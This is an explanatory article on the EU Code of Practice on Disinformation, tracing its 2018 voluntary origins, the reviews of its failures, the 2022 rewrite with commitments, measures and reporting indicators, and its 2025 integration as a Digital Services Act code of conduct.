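# The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation and its conversion into a Digital Services Act code of conduct

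## What the Code and the Digital Services Act are

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation began in October 2018 as a set of voluntary commitments. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and parts of the advertising industry told the European Commission, the EU's executive, how they would limit false and misleading material online. The Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) describes this as the first time anywhere that the industry had agreed to its own standards on disinformation.

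Since 1 July 2025, a rewritten version of the Code has applied as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. Independent auditors check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed, and the European Commission uses the Code as a benchmark when it judges whether they comply with the DSA. Companies can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, but not for breaking the Code itself, which they may decline to sign or may leave. However, if a large platform signs the Code and then neglects its commitments, the Commission can use that as evidence when it assesses the platform's compliance with the DSA, which is mandatory.

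The promises have gone through three versions. In June 2022, the much more detailed 2022 Code replaced the 2018 Code. With small changes, the 2022 text is now the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. It had 42 signatories in February 2025, according to its own page, *The Code*. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, as well as fact-checkers, advertising associations, campaign groups and firms that sell tools for detecting disinformation.

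### What counts as disinformation

The first definition of disinformation, in the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, was fairly narrow. It covered "verifiably false or misleading" information that was created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public on purpose, and that could cause public harm. Public harm meant a threat to democratic processes or to public goods such as health, the environment or security. The definition excluded false rumours passed on in good faith and deliberate but harmless hoaxes.

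In the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which carries over the wording of 2022, the signatories use "Disinformation" with a capital letter as an umbrella for four things:

- **Disinformation** in the strict sense is false or misleading content that people spread in order to deceive, or to gain money or political advantage, and that may cause public harm.
- **Misinformation** is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, for example with friends and family, though its effects can still be harmful.
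- **Information influence operations** are coordinated efforts, domestic or foreign, to sway an audience by deceptive means, which can include suppressing independent sources.
- **Foreign interference in the information space** is a foreign state's coercive and deceptive effort to disrupt the way people form and express their political will.

The word "verifiably" is gone, and intent no longer decides whether something is in scope. The last two entries do not require falsehood. A foreign agency that runs hundreds of fake accounts could fall under them even if every story it posted were true, because the accounts deceive people about who is speaking. Both versions of the Code exclude misleading advertising, reporting errors, satire and parody, and clearly identified partisan news and commentary.

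### Why the EU began with a voluntary code

Most disinformation is legal. Some of it breaks the law, such as when it is hate speech or defrauds consumers, but a person who writes that a vaccine does not work usually commits no offence. *Tackling online disinformation* (2018), the European Commission policy paper that led to the first Code, argued that freedom of expression generally protects legal content even when it is harmful, and that a state's first duty is to refrain from interference and censorship. It cited the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that freedom of expression also covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. A law against false statements would have required officials to decide what was true, possibly during an election campaign.

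The companies wrote the same concern into the 2018 Code. Under the Code, governments should not compel companies to delete lawful messages solely because someone thinks they are "false", and companies should not adopt such a policy voluntarily. They could instead change which material their systems promoted, which sites earned advertising money and which accounts stayed open.

The Commission asked for a code by July 2018, with measurable effects by October. It thought self-regulation could help if companies carried it out properly and someone monitored the results, but it kept open the option of proposing legislation if the results were disappointing. Agence Europe summarized this approach in a 2018 headline, *In context of disinformation, Commission is giving platforms 'a chance'*.

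The free-speech argument only partly explains the choice of a voluntary code. It is a reason not to ban false statements, but a much weaker reason to avoid binding rules on advertising, fake accounts or recommendation algorithms, which the Commission itself held responsible for the spread of disinformation. Its 2018 paper traced the problem to algorithms that favour sensational content because attention brings in revenue, and to advertising that rewards clicks. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit group that studies disinformation campaigns, has for years questioned whether a voluntary instrument can credibly fix problems rooted in the platforms' business models.

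Lack of time was probably a large part of the answer. Elections to the European Parliament were due in May 2019, and no EU law could have been ready by then. The DSA later took from December 2020 to October 2022 to get from proposal to publication, which HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, considers fast for such a complex law in *Cards on the table* (2026). The Commission was also short of evidence because outsiders had little access to platform data. Meanwhile, France and other national governments had begun to draft their own rules. This eventually became an argument for legislating at EU level. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law) in the *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives diverging national laws, including those on online disinformation, as a reason for common rules.

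### Self-regulation, co-regulation and binding law

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules. In the 2018 Code, for example, companies promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" not to take money from accounts and websites that consistently misrepresent themselves. Each company decided what was reasonable. A company that did little risked a critical report from the Commission and perhaps a future law, but no penalty.

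The Code of Conduct is a form of co-regulation, in which the industry keeps its own rules but a law gives them a defined role and a public authority oversees them. Its first commitment is to defund the dissemination of disinformation, and platforms that sell advertising can choose whether to subscribe to it. If a very large platform subscribes, auditors examine how well it carries out the commitment, and the Commission can take their findings into account when it applies the DSA.

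The DSA is binding law, so a company cannot avoid its rules by declining to sign a code. For example, the DSA bans platforms from showing targeted advertisements to children, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*.

These categories overlap in practice. *Tackling Disinformation* (Durach, Bârgăoanu and Nastasiu, 2020) uses "co-regulation" for a framework of cooperation between authorities, platforms, media organisations, researchers and others. In this broad sense, the 2018 Code already leaned towards co-regulation, because the Commission had called for it, set its objectives and threatened legislation. The narrower sense is more useful for understanding the 2025 change, which gave the Code a new legal role when the Commission was already involved.

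An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks began as self-regulation, but a code of practice under the EU's AI Act now calls for developers of the most capable models to write and follow one as a way of complying with the law. The disinformation Code also began as self-regulation, in 2018, and has since moved in a similar direction, so its record provides some early evidence of how companies treat voluntary commitments once a regulator begins to rely on them.

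### What the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms

The DSA is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its rules began to apply to the largest services in August 2023 and to all others in February 2024. Most online services have fairly modest duties, such as explaining to users why a post was removed. The duties relevant to the Code apply only to very large platforms.

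The final text issued by the Council of the European Union sets the threshold at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The Act calls platforms above the threshold VLOPs and search engines above it VLOSEs, but both have the same duties here. The Commission must also adopt a decision designating the service. It normally relies on the user numbers that companies report, but can use other information if a company fails to report them. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission lifts the designation once the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

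More than 20 services have this status, according to *A guide to the Digital Services Act*, an explainer by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube, Google Search and Bing, as well as Amazon, Booking.com and Apple's App Store. The designation and the duties that follow apply whether or not the owner has signed the Code.

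**Assessing risks (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a very large platform must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service or from the way people use it. The Act lists four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them freedom of expression, privacy and the rights of the child
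- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

(The AI Act uses the words "systemic risk" for something else, severe risks from the most capable AI models.)

This list covers disinformation through its effects, chiefly on elections and public health, without naming it. The Act also addresses disinformation by requiring platforms to examine how intentional manipulation of the service, including by fake or automated accounts, influences each risk. The recitals do name disinformation as a source of the societal risks that the law addresses. The list also includes freedom of expression, so a platform that deletes too much lawful speech creates a risk that it must assess.

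**Reducing risks (Article 35).** Once the platform finds a risk, it must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The Act lists measures it may use, including redesigning features, testing and adapting its recommendation system, changing how it displays advertising, labelling deepfakes prominently and working with other companies through a code of conduct. Suppose a video platform discovers before a national election that its recommendation system is promoting clips from a network of fake accounts. It must assess the problem under Article 34 and respond under Article 35, which does not specify whether to close the accounts, change the ranking, add labels or combine these measures.

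The Act also does not make lawful falsehoods illegal. AlgorithmWatch stresses that the law was not designed to order the removal of particular kinds of material unless national or EU law already forbids them. The Act's duties concern how a service works, which allowed legislators to avoid the obstacle that had deterred the Commission from legislating in 2018.

This approach is vague. Platforms do not have to eliminate a risk, and the Act does not specify how far they must reduce it. HIIG describes the regulator's dilemma: platforms will do no more than detailed guidance requires, but if the guidance is loose, nobody can show that they have failed to follow it. A code of conduct is one way to clarify a word like "reasonable". It lists concrete actions, and the companies under supervision help to write the list.

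Each very large platform must hire an independent auditor, at its own expense, to examine its compliance at least once a year. Within three months of receiving the auditor's report, the platform must publish it with its risk assessment and a description of its countermeasures. It may black out confidential passages in the public version but must give the authorities the full text. A compliance team separate from the operating business organises the audit, and its head reports directly to top management. If the company has signed a code of conduct, the team must also monitor those commitments.

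### The Commission and the Board

The Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risk. It decides which services are very large, and it can open investigations and fine companies up to 6% of their global turnover. It also charges each company an annual fee for supervision, up to 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. Smaller services answer to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where they have their main establishment.

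The European Board for Digital Services brings these national coordinators together under the Commission's chairmanship. It advises and cannot fine anyone. Each year, in cooperation with the Commission, it must publish a report on the most prominent systemic risks and good ways to reduce them. The first, which the Polish regulator UKE summarised in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, covered risks including child abuse material, counterfeit goods and the addictiveness of social media. The Board and the Commission also encourage companies to draw up codes of conduct, assess whether the codes meet the Act's aims and monitor whether they achieve their own objectives.

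National regulators help assess the Code, but only the Commission can penalise a very large platform for failing to reduce the risks the Code addresses. HIIG considers this a weakness because the Commission, which holds the strongest enforcement power, is under geopolitical pressure.

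## The first Code and its shortcomings, 2018 to 2021

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's April 2018 paper set the objectives for a code and left the industry to write it. A month later, the Commission convened a forum with two groups. The Working Group, made up of large platforms and advertising associations, drafted the text. The Sounding Board, made up of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and civil society groups, commented on the drafts and gave a final opinion.

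The two groups disagreed from the start about how specific the promises should be. After the first draft in July, the Sounding Board asked for concrete commitments, clarity about who was committing to what, measurable indicators and redress for breaches, according to a European Commission notice. The Working Group produced a new draft in August, with advice from outside lawyers, and another in September. The Sounding Board still could not support the text when the forum met on 17 September. The European Commission's minutes, *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), record that representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists left the meeting. Some members saw no point in continuing unless the companies promised to produce a much better draft quickly.

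At the same meeting, the Commission suggested four improvements. It wanted platforms to disclose how advertisers targeted political ads, to scrutinise advertising on all sites that spread disinformation, and to adopt indicators that would show whether the Code was working. It also proposed changes on the transparency of algorithms, to address concerns the Sounding Board had raised. The companies did not firmly commit to any of these in the final *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*. The commitment on political ads does not mention targeting criteria. The only example of behaviour to act against in the commitment on advertising revenue is misrepresentation, such as a site posing as something it is not. The Code mentions "general information on algorithms" among its aims, but not in its commitments on research. The section on performance indicators mainly lists what a signatory's annual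 report "may include".

A week later, the Sounding Board unanimously rejected the text. In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-called Code of Practice* (2018), its members objected that the text had no common approach, no clear commitment, no measurable objective and no means of enforcement. The Board concluded that it was "by no means self-regulation", because the companies had set up no way to police their own rules. Some members were broadcasters and publishers that compete with platforms for advertising, so they were hardly neutral, but the official reviews of the next three years repeated most of the Board's criticisms.

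### What the signatories promised

The Code came out on 26 September 2018, and the first signatories formally subscribed on 16 October. The European Commission counts 21 commitments, of which 15 fall into five areas and the others mostly concern reporting and review.

- **Advertising placement:** signatories would disrupt the advertising income of accounts and websites that, for example, misrepresent themselves.
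- **Political and issue-based advertising:** they would make political ads recognisable and open to public inspection. They would also make "reasonable efforts" to find a way of disclosing ads about social issues, such as health or the environment.
- **Integrity of services:** they would adopt and enforce policies on identity and on the misuse of bots, which are automated accounts.
- **Consumers:** they would invest in tools that help people judge doubtful news, find different viewpoints and see authoritative sources first.
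- **Researchers:** they would not discourage research done in good faith, and would share data that protected users' privacy "if relevant and possible".

Many of these promises were so vague that they would have been difficult to break. A company could commit to "invest in technological means" of promoting authoritative news without saying how much it would spend, by when, or with what result.

Signatories also chose which commitments to accept, based on their products, technical capabilities and legal position. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), every platform except Twitter accepted all of them. Twitter did not accept the commitments to help users make informed decisions about news that might be false and to prioritise authoritative information in search results and feeds, but it was still allowed to be a signatory.

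The first signatories were Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and five trade associations. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020, and by May 2021 there were 16 signatories. The associations promised only to tell their members about the Code and encourage them to join it or respect its principles, so their signatures did not bind those members. The plan to cut off advertising money depended partly on advertisers, but no brand operating in the EU had signed by September 2020. The Code also did not cover Facebook's messaging services, WhatsApp and Messenger.

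### How the Commission monitored the promises

The Commission's first concern was the European Parliament election of May 2019. In January it published the signatories' first reports, with comments on each company. EUbusiness' *Code of Practice against disinformation* (2019) includes these comments. Facebook had not yet extended its work with fact-checkers to the whole EU or begun its planned research activities. Twitter appeared to have made significant progress against fake accounts, but it had not explained well enough how its advertising rules stopped persistent spreaders of disinformation from promoting their tweets. Facebook, Google and Twitter then reported every month until the election.

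This pressure probably had some effect. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) evaluated how companies carried out the Code during the election and found progress in specific areas, most notably the transparency of political advertising. The European Commission later found that the companies' work on consumers and researchers lagged behind their work in the three areas it had monitored before the vote. The gap may not be entirely due to monitoring, because the companies' work on political ads and fake accounts was already more advanced in January.

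In October 2019 the signatories delivered their first annual self-assessments. They had also promised to choose an independent organisation to review these reports, one of the Code's few clear procedural commitments, but they never did so and faced no penalty. The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) attributes this to poor coordination among the signatories, who had no common representative and struggled to agree on who should carry out the review and how.

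The pandemic led to a second round of frequent reporting. In June 2020 the Commission asked platforms for monthly reports on false information about Covid-19, and that September it published the first set, covering action up to 31 July, as EU Reporter's *Disinformation* (2020) describes. Google blocked or removed more than 82.5 million Covid-related ads in the first eight months of 2020, and Facebook put warnings on 4.6 million items in the EU in August alone. Twitter reported that it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. The European Court of Auditors noted that the companies used different terms and formats, which made such figures hard to compare. A reader could not tell whether Twitter had less misinformation in its ads, had stricter rules for advertisers or had searched less thoroughly.

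### What the reviews found

The European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), which brings together national media regulators, made the most detailed checks. It examined Google, Facebook and Twitter in two phases (ERGA, 2020). The first covered political advertising before the May 2019 election. In the second, 13 national regulators answered the same questions about the commitments to consumers and researchers. They tried to verify the platforms' self-assessments by talking to fact-checkers, academics and consumer groups, and by testing the platforms' tools through ordinary user accounts. Only a few countries had the resources to check the Code's other three areas.

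The self-assessments contained very little information about individual countries, so national regulators had little to verify. In November 2019 the regulators and the Commission sent the platforms specific questions about the 13 countries and again received mostly general answers.

Regulators could examine political advertising more directly, because the platforms had opened searchable archives of political ads. They found problems in each of the three countries where they checked the archives during an election:

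- In Hungary, the regulator looked at 816 Facebook ads and found some from political organisations that had no political label in the archive. Some ads named a private individual as the sponsor, and the regulator could not verify who had really paid.
- In Poland, several party ads ran on YouTube but were missing from Google's archive. Twitter's archive was out of action for the two weeks before polling day and returned immediately afterwards.
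- In the United Kingdom, Google identified a sponsor by the web address to which the ad linked. A party could therefore pay for an ad that appeared to come from an opponent.

A German expert also found that Facebook's "Paid for by" notice disappeared when a user shared a political ad. These were small checks in a few countries, so they cannot show how common each fault was. Better data might have shown this, but none of the three platforms gave regulators access to its full set of ads, which they needed to count the political ads it had failed to label. The regulators suggested that platforms provide an extract with every ad from a given period. They requested data through the Commission in May and October 2019, but the platforms supplied nothing more.

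The Commission's own assessment, in September 2020, drew largely on other people's work: the self-assessments, the regulators' report, and a consultancy's interviews with signatories, regulators, academics and campaigners, along with the Commission's report on the 2019 elections. Commission staff credited the Code with real changes. Platforms had introduced public archives of political ads in the EU for the first time, which showed, for example, that Facebook had carried about 444,000 such ads, worth €31.5 million, between March and September 2019.

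The staff grouped the failures under four headings: uneven application, unclear definitions, gaps in coverage and the limits of self-regulation. The first three often resulted from how the Code was drafted. Platforms had concentrated on "imposter websites", which misrepresent who they are, and it was unclear whether the platforms had acted against sites that openly and persistently published disinformation. Both the Sounding Board and the Commission had wanted to close this gap in September 2018. All the platforms had committed to work on a definition of issue-based advertising, but only Facebook had developed one. The Code also left out the Commission's 2018 objective of restricting the targeting of political ads.

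The fourth heading concerned the voluntary model. The only sanction was expulsion, which required companies to act against one of their peers and would hurt only a company that cared about its reputation. Signatories also bore costs that their competitors avoided, and people who spread disinformation could move to services that had not signed. The European Commission believed this had happened early in the pandemic, when conspiracy videos about Covid-19 spread on TikTok, which had not yet signed. The Code also had no complaints procedure for users whose posts or accounts a platform had wrongly restricted.

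In June 2021, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded that the Code had fallen short of its aim of holding platforms accountable. Its audit covered the EU's whole action plan against disinformation up to September 2020, including the Code. The auditors had reviewed documents, surveyed all 27 member states and interviewed officials, platforms, regulators, fact-checkers and academics. The signatories' reports measured activity, such as how many accounts a company had removed, without a baseline such as how many new accounts people had created. The Commission could not verify the figures and, at the time of the audit, had not given signatories a better reporting template. The earlier evaluations had not led to any changes in the Code.

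None of these reviews established whether Europeans were seeing less disinformation. The consultancy had proposed measuring this by recruiting representative groups of users in each country and tracking, with their consent, how often they came across known sources of disinformation. Its report, the European Commission's *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), still recommended keeping the Code as a common framework. Both the consultancy and the media regulators favoured co-regulation with some means of enforcement.

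### The 2021 Guidance

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and on 26 May 2021 it issued Guidance on how it expected the signatories to rewrite the Code (European Commission, 2021). It singled out advertising revenue as an area where they had made too little progress. It wanted platforms to exclude people who systematically posted debunked material from programmes that share advertising income, and to keep websites that persistently spread disinformation out of their advertising networks. It also hoped that brands, advertising technology firms, payment services, messaging services and fact-checkers would join the Code.

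Several requests addressed the failures of the first three years. Signatories could still decline a commitment, but they would have to justify this publicly if the commitment was relevant to their service. Services with a higher risk of spreading disinformation would report every six months, using common templates and giving figures for each member state. EUbusiness' *Guidance to strengthen the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2021), which reproduces the Commission's questions and answers, describes two sets of indicators, one for the results of each company's policies and one for the Code's overall effect on disinformation. A permanent task force chaired by the Commission would keep the text up to date.

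In the Guidance, the Commission also said it wanted the rewritten Code to become a code of conduct under Article 35 of its DSA proposal, which became Article 45 of the final law. It told very large platforms that they would benefit from taking part because the DSA would soon require them to assess and reduce the same risks. This gave companies a reason to sign that they did not have in 2018.

The Commission's version of co-regulation was weaker than the one the regulators' group ERGA had recommended. ERGA had wanted all platforms of a relevant size to take on the obligations, with conventional regulation as a possible fallback. It had also wanted a separate law on disinformation. Under the Commission's plan, signing the Code would remain voluntary even after the DSA took effect.

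### Did lobbying shape the path to co-regulation?

In EDMO Belux's *Recording of the webinar with Alvaro Oleart and Luis Bouza‐García*, the two academics connect the move from self-regulation to co-regulation with the "framing power" of Big Tech's business lobbies, meaning their ability to influence how officials understand a problem and therefore which solutions officials consider reasonable. If they are right, co-regulation was less of a break with the past than it appears, since companies would still write the commitments and choose among them.

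Platforms and advertisers wrote the 2018 Code and left out improvements that the Commission had suggested nine days before publication. They defended loose performance indicators as necessary because their business models differed, and as a result nobody could compare their reports. This shows the influence of companies that the Commission had invited to do the drafting, but it is weaker evidence about the later decision to move to co-regulation.

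That decision had other advocates. The media regulators and the consultants both recommended co-regulation in May 2020, after finding that voluntary reports did not give them enough to check. Co-regulation could give the regulators more power, but that interest was different from the platforms'. The DSA also brought binding duties and large fines, which an industry that wanted to be left alone would have had little reason to seek. Companies may still prefer regulation in some cases. When Facebook declined to limit the targeting of political ads, it argued that any limits should come from regulators and apply to the whole industry. This could reflect a sincere view about who should make the rules for elections, or a wish to avoid acting before its competitors did.

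Lobbying more plausibly explains what the Commission left voluntary in 2021, especially the freedom to decline commitments or not sign at all. But the Commission had also argued since 2018 that the state should not police lawful speech, and a compulsory code on disinformation would have come closer to doing so. Either lobbying or this concern could explain the voluntary terms, so the text of the Guidance does not show how much the lobbying mattered.

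## The 2022 Code and how its commitments work

The signatories began rewriting the Code in June 2021, a month after the Commission issued its Guidance, and 34 organisations signed the new text on 16 June 2022. The 2018 Code had 21 commitments. The 2022 Code had 44, with 128 measures listed under them. (The European Commission's *A strengthened EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* gives 127, but the numbered measures in the text add up to 128.)

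Platforms and advertising associations again helped write the text, this time with fact-checkers and campaign groups, which could only comment on drafts in 2018. At the launch, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová spoke of Russia "weaponising disinformation", as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission launches Code of Practice to combat online disinformation*. The Commission treated the text as the signatories' own work and did not endorse it, though it considered that the Code as a whole met the expectations in its Guidance.

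### What the Code covers

Six chapters of *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) deal with disinformation itself, and three with running the Code.

| Area | Commitments | Measures | What signatories promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising money | 1–3 | 13 | Stop disinformation from earning advertising revenue, and keep it out of ads |
| Political advertising | 4–13 | 28 | Label political and issue ads, check who pays for them and archive them |
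| Integrity of services | 14–16 | 7 | Act against fake accounts, bots, impersonation, malicious deepfakes and similar manipulation |
| Users | 17–25 | 25 | Design services that spread less disinformation, and help people to judge and report what they see |
| Researchers | 26–29 | 14 | Open up data and support independent research |
| Fact-checkers | 30–33 | 12 | Pay for fact-checkers' work and use it throughout the EU |
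| Transparency Centre | 34–36 | 14 | Publish policies and reports on a shared website |
| Task-force | 37 | 6 | Take part in a permanent body that maintains the Code |
| Monitoring | 38–44 | 9 | Report regularly, develop indicators and undergo audits |

The last three rows contain 29 of the 128 measures. A company can therefore accept a fair number of measures without promising anything about disinformation itself, so the total it accepts should be interpreted with some care.

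Several measures address faults that reviewers had found in the 2018 Code. Under Measure 6.4, a political ad must keep its label when someone shares it on the same platform. Under Measure 7.1, platforms check the sponsor's identity before the ad runs. Their archives should contain every political and issue ad, with the amount spent, the number of times people saw it and the criteria used to choose the audience. This information should stay public for at least five years. Users can appeal when a platform labels or demotes their posts. The Code now also covers messaging services, on condition that nothing weakens encryption.

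Platforms promise to explain to users why they are seeing a political ad, but the Code still has no measure limiting how advertisers may target such ads, though the Commission had wanted limits since 2018.

Many of the promises also keep the first Code's cautious wording. Companies that sell advertising promise to take "commercial and technically feasible steps" to show advertisers where their ads appear, and platforms promise to open data to researchers "wherever safe and practicable". The larger change from 2018 is that nearly every measure now lists what the signatory must report.

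### From a promise to a reported figure

Commitment 2, for example, is a general promise to prevent people from using advertising systems to spread disinformation. Four measures under it set out what signatories will do. Under Measure 2.3, they adapt their ad review systems so that ads that break their disinformation policies do not run.

Each measure has two kinds of reporting requirements. A qualitative reporting element (QRE) is a written description, and a service-level indicator (SLI) is a figure, usually given for each service and each member state. For Measure 2.3, the company describes the systems and procedures it uses to check ads. It also reports how many ads it removed or prohibited, and how many people the removed ads had reached.

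In one example cited by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, Meta reported removing over 4.4 million ads from Facebook and Instagram in EU countries between January and June 2024, including more than 170,000 under its misinformation policy. These figures are more precise than most of what companies reported under the 2018 Code. However, they do not show how many such ads Meta missed, so a rise in removals could mean better enforcement or more bad ads.

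Some indicators have produced information not available elsewhere. Under SLI 26.2.1, platforms report how many researchers applied for data, how many they accepted and how long they took to reply. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, the Code's reports have been the only source of figures on how platforms handle researchers' applications for public data under the DSA. The group, which studies democracy and elections, signed the Code in 2023.

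Each company's subscription document lists the commitments and measures it accepts for each service, so Google can accept a measure for YouTube and decline it for Search. Democracy Reporting International counted 132 items open to subscription, made up of the Code's measures and four commitments that have no measures of their own. In 2022 TikTok accepted 114 of them, Facebook 112, Microsoft Advertising 49 and WhatsApp 33. The average for the 11 services was about 77, or 58%. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a messaging app has no recommendation system and an advertising network has no posts to label.

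Signatories had six months to implement the commitments they had accepted and one more month to submit their first reports, which they did in January 2023. Since then, very large platforms have reported every six months and other signatories once a year, all using common templates.

Smaller companies and non-commercial signatories may adapt the measures to their size and role. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of about 60 fact-checking organisations, has no advertising system, so it rewrote Measure 2.2 as an offer to help platforms identify disinformation in ads. The network stated in its report for the second half of 2024, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that no platform had discussed the matter with it in that period.

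### Fact-checking, from the promise to the figures

Commitments 30 to 32 concern platforms' dealings with fact-checkers and together contain 11 measures, 13 qualitative reporting elements and five service-level indicators. In Commitment 33, the fact-checkers themselves promise to be independent and follow strict ethical rules.

In Commitment 30, platforms promise a framework for cooperation with fact-checkers that is, among other things, "financially sustainable" and non-discriminatory. Under Measure 30.1, they sign agreements with independent fact-checking organisations to cover every member state. In their reports, they describe the agreements, name each organisation unless it objects for fear of retribution or violence, and explain what resources they have provided for each country. The indicator is the number of agreements, by language and, where relevant, by service.

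Under Measure 30.2, platforms commit to paying fact-checkers fairly. The Code does not define fair payment, but fact-checkers are also supposed to report whether they consider the payments fair. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network undertook to poll its members on this. In its report for the second half of 2024, the space for the answer contains only the drafting note "no polling data; what to report?"

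Commitment 31 is about what platforms do with the fact-checks. They promise to "integrate, showcase, or otherwise consistently use" fact-checkers' work in all member states and languages. Under Measure 31.2, those that build fact-checks into their services use quick and effective methods, such as labels or information panels. Three indicators apply to this work:

- how far the service uses fact-checks in each member state, for example the number of articles published, their reach and the number of posts that fact-checkers reviewed
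- an estimate of the effect, such as how many posts the platform labelled or how users' behaviour changed once they saw a label
- baseline figures that put the first two in context

The third indicator responds to the European Court of Auditors' complaint about missing baselines. If a platform labels 10,000 videos, readers need to know whether fact-checkers examined 12,000 or 12 million. The signatories left the choice of baseline figures for later discussion. The fact-checkers' network then proposed a list of ideal metrics, which the signatories commented on and adapted for different services.

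Platforms also agreed under Commitment 31 to help create and fund a common repository of fact-checks within 12 months. The network drew up a plan for it, but every platform signatory had dropped the measure by the time the network published its report.

Under Commitment 32, platforms give fact-checkers information about the effects of their fact-checks. A fact-checker who has shown that a video is false could learn, for example, whether the platform labelled it and how many people clicked on the correction. Platforms also describe the tools they offer for sharing this information and report how many fact-checkers use them.

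Suppose a video service operates in Slovenia and has accepted all of these commitments. Its report should show whether it has an agreement covering Slovene, with whom, how many videos the fact-checkers reviewed there and how many the service labelled as a result. If it has no Slovene partner, it has plainly failed to meet Measure 30.1. If it has one partner who checks five videos a year, compliance is much harder to judge, because the Code sets no minimum number of checks, deadline for applying labels or level of payment. An outsider could use the figures to criticise the company but not to establish a breach.

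Commitment 21, in the chapter on users, includes one of the more demanding figures on fact-checking. Platforms report how often people saw a fact-check compared with how often they saw the original false post, which would show whether corrections reach an audience of similar size. A platform that considers this measure unsuitable for its service may substitute another if it explains why.

### The Task-force and the Transparency Centre

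The Permanent Task-force, chaired by the Commission, maintains the Code between revisions. Its members are the signatories, the media regulators' group ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which the EU set up in 2020 to bring together fact-checkers, researchers and others who study disinformation. The full Task-force meets at least every six months, and subgroups work on particular subjects in between. The fact-checkers' network, for example, chairs the subgroup on fact-checking.

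The Task-force is responsible for much of the detail that the signatories left out of the Code. It agrees on the reporting templates, reviews the indicators and maintains a list of tactics used to manipulate platforms, such as buying fake followers or leaking hacked documents. It can also update the commitments when technology or law changes. It takes all these decisions by consensus, which makes the results easier for companies to accept. But a single platform can also block a reporting requirement it dislikes, and the Commission cannot outvote that platform.

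The Transparency Centre is a public website that the signatories fund and keep up to date. Those that have more money and pose a greater risk contribute more. The site holds their subscription documents and reports, and lists the policies each service uses to carry out each commitment. Companies promise to record policy changes there within 30 days. The site was meant to let readers search by commitment, service and country.

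### Structural indicators

Service-level indicators measure what a company does, while the structural indicators are supposed to track how much disinformation circulates on each service and across the EU, and so measure whether the Code works. None of the reviews of the 2018 Code had been able to establish whether that Code worked.

The signatories agreed that a working group would start within a month of signature and make a proposal within six months, and that they would publish a first set of indicators within nine months. The platforms would supply the data and other signatories would do the measuring, so that the platforms did not assess themselves. The measurements still depend on data that only the platforms hold, which is a weakness of this arrangement.

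The signatories published a first set of indicators intended to show the Code's overall effect, but this work was still unfinished in February 2025, more than two and a half years after the Code was signed. When the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services assessed the Code that month, they were still asking platforms for "all the necessary data" to fill gaps in their reports and develop the indicators further, according to the press release *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

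### The Rapid Response System

The 2022 Code asked the Task-force to set up a rapid response system for elections and crises, because six-monthly reports are of little use in the last week of an election campaign. Under Commitment 42, signatories also provide special reports during these periods if the Commission asks.

The system first operated as a pilot during the European Parliament elections of June 2024. According to the Transparency Centre, it lets fact-checkers, campaign groups and other signatories that are not platforms quickly alert platforms to posts, accounts or trends that they consider a threat to the election. The platform then discusses the alert with them in light of its own policies, but the alert does not oblige it to remove anything. For example, if a fact-checker reports a network of fake accounts spreading a false polling date, the platform decides whether the accounts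 break its rules and what to do about them.

The Rapid Response System runs only for a limited period around each vote. A Commission spokesman told reporters, including the Irish news site Gript, that the signatories had activated it before Hungary's April 2026 election until one week after polling day. EDMO warns its national hubs that people have confused the system with the Rapid Alert System, a separate EU scheme from 2019. In February 2025, the Commission and the Board asked the signatories to extend the Rapid Response System to all national elections and crises.

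### Choosing commitments and leaving the Code

Three clauses in the preamble determine how much the Code can demand of a company.

The signatories finished the 2022 Code before the DSA became law. The text "aims to become a Code of Conduct under Article 35 of the DSA", which was the article on codes of conduct in the draft law. The next clause gives very large platforms a reason to take part, because signing up to every commitment relevant to their services "should be considered as a possible risk mitigation measure". Since the measure is only "possible", a platform that signed everything could cite the Code when the Commission asked how it was reducing risks to elections, but the Commission could still decide that this was not enough.

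The second clause lets signatories accept only the commitments and measures "of relevance" to their products and services. If a company declines one as irrelevant, it must explain why in the subscription document. The 2018 Code had no similar requirement. But the company judges relevance for itself, and the Code gives nobody the power to reject a poor explanation. The European Commission confirmed that signatories decide which commitments to accept.

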